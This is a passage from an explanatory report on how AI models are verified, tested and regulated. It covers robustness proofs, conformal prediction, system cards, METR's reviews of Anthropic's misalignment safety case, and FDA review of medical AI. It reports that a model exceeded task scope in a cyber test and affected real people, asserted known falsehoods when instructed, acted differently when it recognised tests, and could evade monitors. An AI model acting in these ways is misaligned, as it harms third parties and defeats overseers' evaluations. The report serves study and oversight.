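Four pieces are enough to prove the claim here, but a network with thousands of inputs may need an unmanageable number. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on the worst cases as networks grow. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits that result to Katz and colleagues in 2017, and adds that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually "sound but incomplete". Any proof they produce is valid, but they may fail to prove a true claim.

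### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

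The largest network in the main track was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for it, which covered small changes to as little as one pixel or as much as the whole image. VGGNet16 is large for this kind of proof, but large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

Small models can also be hard to verify. The competition included two vision transformers, which are image models built on the same design as language models. Each had fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's organisers had removed the cases where they could find a violation, so a faulty tool that always returned "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other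 benchmarks.

Most of the image problems concern robustness, the property that no change up to a given size in any pixel will alter the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with pixel changes measured in steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

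| Model | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proof attempts that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Two steps of brightness are barely visible, but even this guarantee required the developers to train the models specially to be robust and provably so. That training lowers accuracy; ordinary models have scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. The wide model is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, probably because more of its proofs hit the 1,000-second time limit.

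Certified accuracy is also measured on a test set. The proofs cover only the 10,000 test images and small changes to them, so the 66% may not hold for other images.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid violation, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its two developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the network when it runs. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

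### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for a model of any size, because it uses only the model's answers. A developer makes many copies of an image such as an X-ray and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. The developer then runs the model on every copy and reports the majority answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the majority answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies. Then no change to the X-ray smaller than

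*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and *R* is 0.32.

The formula works because changing the image by a distance *d* shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *d*, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the majority's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). A change of 0.2 could reduce it from 90% to 68.5%, and a change of 0.32 to 50%, at which point the answer might change.

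The developer cannot run the model on all possible noisy copies and so has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the majority answer, the lower end of the Wilson interval for *p* is 88.0%, and using that figure reduces *R* to 0.29. The guarantee then holds at the interval's confidence level instead of with certainty. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* from the rule of three is 99.7%, which limits *R* to about 0.69.

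These distances are smaller than they sound. *R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A single value could change by 0.32 if no others changed. If all 150,528 values in a VGGNet16 input image changed equally, each could change by only 0.0008, about a fifth of one brightness step.

The method is also slow, since each X-ray takes a thousand or more runs of the model. More noise gives a larger *R* but hides fine detail such as small lesions, so the model makes more mistakes. The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also receive the guarantee.

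### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the system gives a list of possible answers instead of one. The developer chooses how often the list must contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time, and accepts that the other lists will omit it.

Suppose the tuberculosis company wants its software to distinguish active disease, old scarring and healthy lungs. It sets aside 99 X-rays with known answers as a calibration set. (The name is unfortunate, because the method works even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.) For each one, the company computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

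*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where *n* is the number of calibration cases and α is the accepted error rate. With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. Say the 90th score is 0.65. For a new X-ray, the system lists every answer with a score of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives active disease 48%, scarring 40% and healthy lungs 12%, the list contains the first two.

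The list is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument needs no assumption about the model, but it fails under distribution shift.

The 90% is an average over both calibration sets and patients. The rate from any one set of 99 calibration cases will vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The rate can also differ between groups of patients, since a list that contains the truth for 828 of 900 men (92%) and 72 of 100 women (72%) has an overall rate of exactly 90%.

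The company can fix the second problem by calibrating separately for men and women, which gives each group its own threshold and its own guarantee. To do this, it has to know each patient's group and have enough calibration cases in each. A 90% rate requires at least nine cases per group. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, and the system would have to list every possible answer. If the model is less accurate for women, their lists will tend to be longer and so less useful to the doctor, even though they contain the correct answer as often as men's lists do.

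A system that listed all three answers for 90% of patients and none for the rest would meet the guarantee without using the X-rays, so a buyer should ask how long the lists are.

Some verifiers use the same idea on networks too large for their exact methods. Ladner and colleagues describe two, NNV and n2v, which give only probabilistic guarantees in this mode.

### Proving a test result without revealing the model

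A company may refuse to show its model to an auditor because the model is a trade secret. It can still use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains how this applies to AI audits.

First the company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's internal numbers. The code doesn't reveal the numbers, but the company can't later pass off another model as the one behind it. Next, the company rewrites the test as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, with lookup tables for steps such as ReLU. It then generates a proof, which the auditor's software checks. The proof establishes that the company knows secret numbers *w* for which

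*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the circuit, *x* is the public test data and *y* is the public result. In words, it might say that the model behind this commitment classified 1,900 of these 2,000 X-rays correctly. Later the company can also prove to a customer that a particular answer came from the same model.

The guarantee holds only if the cryptography is practically impossible to break. Generating a proof also takes far more computing time than running the test. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs suitable for audits on request. For a constant stream of answers, they discuss schemes that reduce the computation by proving only a random sample.

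Researchers have used such proofs for accuracy and for fairness measures such as equal selection rates. The proof shows only that the calculation is correct, so it is still valid even if the test set contains the wrong patients or biased labels, like the cost records in the Obermeyer study.

A proof of accuracy can also mislead if the company knows the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest company with this knowledge can get a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that is right less than 30% of the time on new cases of the same kind. They propose using test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the company has to commit to its model before it sees the test, and the auditor needs fresh cases for each audit, so public benchmarks are unsuitable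 however good the cryptography is.

### Proofs of fairness

Most work on proving fairness concerns individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same decision. A verifier can check this the same way it checks robustness, with the protected attribute as the input that varies.

The small network from Ma and colleagues fails this test. Suppose *x*₁ is the protected attribute, *x*₂ is an ordinary attribute that may differ slightly between similar people, and the system accepts anyone whose output is at least 0. A person with *x*₁ = 4 and *x*₂ = 0 gets an output of 0.2 and is accepted, while a similar person with *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 1 gets −0.6 and is rejected.

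Ma and colleagues also repair such models. Their method first trains the earlier layers to treat similar people more alike, then finds the smallest change to the last layer that lets the bounds prove that those people receive the same decision. Loose bounds make this repair change the weights more than necessary. In the example, interval bounds require both weights of −0.1 to shrink to about −0.036, when −0.0625 would be enough. The team therefore uses tighter bounds that account for how the two ReLUs depend on the same inputs.

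The guarantee covers only the people in a chosen repair set and those similar to them. For everyone else, the only evidence is encouraging test results. On four standard data sets, the repair removed about 96% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

Other tools check a finished model without changing it. According to *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), Fairify either certifies a network as individually fair or produces a pair of people whom the network treats differently, but it can't identify which of these pairs matter most. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes a method that links two copies of a network and searches for a pair of inputs on which the copies disagree. The search found violations in models that developers had already treated for bias. It proves fairness only if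 it covers every path through the network, and there are usually too many paths for this to be practical.

Equal selection or error rates between groups are harder to prove, because they depend on who applies as well as on the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that compute upper and lower bounds on these rates. The methods need a mathematical description of the population, and if it is wrong, the bounds may not hold for the real applicants.

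Individual fairness is also a narrow property. A hiring model that never uses the applicant's sex passes automatically, even if it marks down career breaks, which are more common among women. A model that rejects everyone also passes. The property is hard even to state for X-rays, because a patient's sex is not a separate input that a verifier can switch.

### The specification problem

A proof is only as useful as the specification, the written property it establishes. Tambon and colleagues describe three properties that the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed as a basis for approving systems. The specified behaviour must match what people want (intent), the system must do what the specification says (correctness), and anything else it does must not be unacceptably dangerous (acceptability). A verifier can help with correctness, but people have to judge whether the specification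 matches their intent.

Engineers can sometimes write a good specification. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. The networks take five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and engineers wrote ten properties for them. Checking these properties originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. Each proof covers every combination of inputs in the range, including ones too rare to turn up in a test.

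For ordinary language, the specification is itself an approximation. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Ideally, every rewording of the question would get the same classification. No one can list every rewording, so the researchers generated some, converted them to points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the same classification. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, and some points inside it may match no sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662, but a violation at a point that matches no sentence would not affect any user.

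Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, make a similar point about self-driving cars, for which robustness to changes in image contrast matters less than robustness to changes in the weather. Changes in contrast are much easier to write as a formula, so there is some risk that developers will prove whichever properties are easiest to formalise.

"Reads the X-ray correctly" has no complete specification, because one would have to list, for every possible image, whether the patient has tuberculosis, and anyone who could write that would not need a trained model. "Behaves fairly" has no complete specification either, since the common measures of fairness conflict and people disagree about which one should apply. The company can still prove that the model meets partial requirements, for instance that brightening an image slightly never changes the answer, and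 can fix any violation it finds before release. But a model that called every X-ray healthy would also meet that requirement, so the company still has to test its model on patients with known diagnoses.

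## Testing general-purpose models before release

A developer can't validate a general-purpose model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as a whole. People ask the same model to write software, explain a rental contract and tell them where to vote, and no test set can represent all of its uses. A company can validate an X-ray model by deciding what it is for, recruiting the right patients and counting the errors. Developers of general-purpose models instead measure them on many separate tasks, look for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. A hospital that wants to use such a model to answer patients' letters still has to test it on that task.

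### A release in autumn 2026

Before a release, the developer runs the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models. Staff check how often the model invents facts and whether its answers vary with a person's race or sex. They also try to make it misbehave, and they may give outside evaluators early access. The developer then publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests and known faults.

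Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The company sells its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, for a later version, Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model for approved organisations in those fields.

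One of the outside evaluators was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its summary (METR, 2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR added a small number of its own tests. So even the outside part of the card draws mainly on the maker's own evidence, much as an FDA review does. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

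### Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

In one test in the Mythos 5.1 card, the model has to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

A net score typically subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. For example, if an old version of a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20, its net score is 40. If the new version gets 63 right and 24 wrong, its net score is 39. A benchmark that counted only right answers would rank the new version higher.

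The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a measure of this tendency to guess. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and computes the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. If a model is right on 60 of 100 questions and its guess rate is 59%, it gave wrong answers to about 24 of the remaining 40 and declined to answer the other 16.

The table gives the rates that Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last two columns are calculated as if every model got 60 of 100 questions right, which is not the models' real accuracy.

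| Model | Guess rate | Wrong answers | Admissions of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 4 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 |

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", so readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. A model that is right on 95 of 100 questions with a rate of 59% gives three wrong answers, while one that is right on 50 with a rate of 11% gives five or six. A buyer needs both the accuracy and the guess rate, but neither shows whether a user could tell when the model is guessing. In its card for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

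The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that the model was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a company's standing instructions told it to, if it judged the harm to be low. This is useful to a customer, who would still have to find out which falsehoods the model considers harmless. A hospital also cannot work out from a closed-book score how often the model would be wrong about its patients' medicines.

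### Bias in answers and in decisions

A common benchmark for bias is BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. The model reads about two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, and has to say which of them couldn't manage it. One version of the text doesn't say who it was, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype. A biased model names the grandfather in both versions, even when the text says it was the grandson.

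The results in a system card's summary can be very general. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. Readers need to know how well the earlier models did to interpret this result.

Tests of what a model writes about groups may also miss bias in what it decides for their members. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in everyday decisions. They took activities from a US survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable options and no wording that hinted at a group. For each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, a language model invented 20 characters with names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then played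 each character and chose an option.

Alexander and colleagues measured the gap between the group with the highest share choosing an option and the group with the lowest. For example, 25% of the very conservative characters chose to complete the census online, while all the other characters did, a gap of 75 percentage points. But small groups can produce large gaps by chance. If every character in six racial groups of 20 had a 50% chance of choosing an option, the gap would still average about 28 points. They therefore kept a case only if its gap was statistically significant.

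Researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group and found 506 cases of bias. Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. An assistant that made such assumptions about a real user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records if something went wrong.

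The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the team was searching for it. If a scenario showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could rewrite it up to three times. With four tries at the 5% level, an unbiased combination would have up to a 19% chance of producing a case, so luck could account for at most about 150 of the 804 combinations. Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, ranked the groups in the same order in 93% and 94% of the 306 cases they reran. But the reruns used the same characters, so an accidental difference between the characters could have affected them too. The study also told the models which group each character belonged to, while a real assistant would often have to infer it.

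Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. Participants who saw the same pair of cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, and some dismissed a gap because it matched their own stereotypes. A developer that relies on ordinary raters to find bias could miss biases that most raters find believable.

### Trying to make the model misbehave

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people try to get the model to do what it should refuse. Anthropic's June card describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible. The rule of three doesn't give an upper bound on the risk after a run of failed attacks, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random, and someone may think of a new attack even after 3,000 have failed.

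Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. For the November 2026 card on version 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk.

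Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with that conclusion but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. A medical test without a pass mark has the same weakness. The participants' guesses about what they could have done without the model are also weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it.

Testing a model can itself cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does as standard. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

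That is 21% of runs. Yet Anthropic reports in its Opus 5 card that the model tried to get round restrictions or access a service illegitimately in under 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that the rate for Mythos 5 was about the same. Both figures can be correct, though neither predicts what a customer will see. A single run contains many outputs, and the institute's task was itself an attack, unlike most of what Anthropic's staff ask for.

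### How good scores mislead

Test questions get into training data because people post them online, often with the answers. If a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's problems without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 76%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues tested for this contamination by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. An evaluator can avoid contamination by keeping its questions secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

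Benchmarks are often poor measures of the abilities they are meant to test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something with a disputed definition, such as reasoning or safety. A benchmark can also test an unrelated skill. If the answer key for a reasoning problem has "12" and the scoring program rejects "twelve", the score partly measures whether the model follows formatting rules.

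Only 16% of the benchmarks in that review came with statistical tests for comparing models, which matters when a developer runs hundreds of benchmarks. A developer that compared two equally good models on 212 benchmarks would find differences significant at the 5% level on about 11 of them by chance, and could put those 11 in an announcement.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do. For the November card, Anthropic had an investigator review the transcripts of the model's automated behaviour tests, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did, up from 35% for version 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction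 or size of this effect.

The missing figure, which is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 5% of those it doesn't. If it recognised 43% of the scenarios, the developer would measure a misbehaviour rate of 3.3%, but the rate in real use would be nearer 5%. If recognition made no difference, the measured rate would need no correction.

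The system people use can also differ from the one that was tested, even when the underlying model is the same, because of further training or safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 by the firm Vals AI, which let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whenever Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pair scored 93%. Counting the refusals as failures cut this to 56%. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a chemist who looked only at the index would not have seen the large drop on science questions.

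Standing instructions also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic's June card reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded less well than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the instructions the model receives on claude.ai. Companies that build apps through the developer interface write their own instructions, so their users may not benefit from the change.

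A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections depended on this difference. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

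Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Even if Anthropic is right, people who use Claude through another company's app may not have those safeguards either. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

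### The structured safety argument

Test results alone don't show that a model is safe to use, so some developers write a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. Engineers already used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives the reasoning and evidence for each. A critic can then reject one step without disputing the rest.

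Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if the company were wrong.

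The claim about unknown misalignment shows how the parts fit together:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely |
| Reasoning | Several separate lines of evidence each make it less likely |
| Evidence | Experience with earlier models, experiments that trained models badly on purpose, a review of how these models were trained, and tests of their behaviour |

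An argument like this depends on whether its steps are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 5% and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it is 30%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1.5%. But a model that can conceal misalignment from the tests may also be good at evading monitors. If safeguards would fail 80% of the time against such a model, the chance of both is 4%.

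METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training.

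METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the supporting argument, and its own reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. Anthropic lists related limitations of its argument, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A customer told only that an outside evaluator had agreed the risk was low would not know about these reservations.

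A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), deals with the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that version 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz disagreed, but the decision was Anthropic's to make.

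### Who may test, and with what powers

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. The last row describes the work behind the second review and METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR's work, by date of publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
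| Review on misalignment (October) | The internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication; did neither |
| Reviews on AI research (November) | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR had more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November conclusions, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence that was redacted.

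On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Akinai (2026) reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every leading AI company take in such evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

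Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, while a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR's October review was blunt about Anthropic's methods, which is some evidence against the charge of closeness but doesn't address Anthropic's power to end METR's access.

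Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents used inside the companies. Government institutes such as AISI are more independent of the industry, but they too need the developer's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off before release, unless a law requires it.

US politicians and companies argued over such a law in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

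On 16 October, Politico published a more cautious draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no law, because it would override so many state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

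Licensing evaluators would work much like accreditation. A public body could turn away testers who lacked skill or had ties to the developer, and developers could no longer choose the most lenient tester. But few organisations can test the strongest models, and strict independence rules might exclude some of the most experienced ones. Without licensing, more groups could start testing sooner, but each reader of a system card would have to judge the evaluator's quality.

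## Premarket review of medical AI in the United States

US law forbids companies to sell most new medical devices that carry any real risk until the FDA agrees, whereas Anthropic decides for itself when a model is ready for release. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices goes back to 1995 and had reached 1,357 devices by December 2025, 78% of them in radiology, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. This record is long enough to study what the review catches and what it misses.

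### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need (FDA, 2025). Class I devices need only general controls. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance standard. Class III devices support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and the agency knows too little about them to rely on general and special controls.

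| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to it |
| De Novo | No comparable device exists, but the risk is low or moderate | General and special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective |

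Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this route does not require a maker to test the device on patients in advance. The maker names an older device, called the predicate, and compares its own device with it. In its draft guidance of January 2025, FDA accepts that an AI device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

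A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for the next one. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence pass down such chains. Accuracy could also fall from one device to the next. Suppose reviewers regard a new device as equivalent if its sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points (an invented figure) below its predicate's. If the first device catches 90% of cases and each successor uses the full allowance, the fifth successor catches only 80%, even though each one passed its comparison. Reviewers can prevent this drift only by also holding each device to a fixed minimum.

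The De Novo pathway is for devices without a predicate. Delivery Date AI, for example, predicts from ultrasound images when a pregnant woman will give birth. The FDA granted its De Novo request in February 2026 and put it in class II, according to Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI (DEN250007)*. Makers of similar software can now use it as a predicate and take the 510(k) route.

The FDA can also move a whole type of device from one review route to another. Medical image analyzers, which draw a doctor's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal, used to need premarket approval. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) proposed letting them use the "less burdensome" 510(k) route, and FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) made the change final. Makers of very similar software may therefore have faced quite different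 requirements, depending on the year they applied.

### What the file has to show

The binding requirements for a type of device are fairly general. For example, the special controls for triage software, which moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's reading list, require the maker to describe the algorithm in detail, including its inputs, its outputs and how it affects clinical practice. The maker also has to test the software on enough cases from important subgroups to estimate its performance in each. The rule lists patients with related diseases and images taken in different ways as examples of subgroups, but doesn't mention sex, age or race.

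The draft guidance is more explicit about these groups. It recommends that makers collect evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly, but FDA does not require them to follow this recommendation. FDA put the guidance on the second-priority list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to finalise it, MedTech Dive reported, and in October FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the following year. No final version seems to have come out by early December.

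Few published studies of radiology products report results by group, so a hospital usually has to ask the maker for them.

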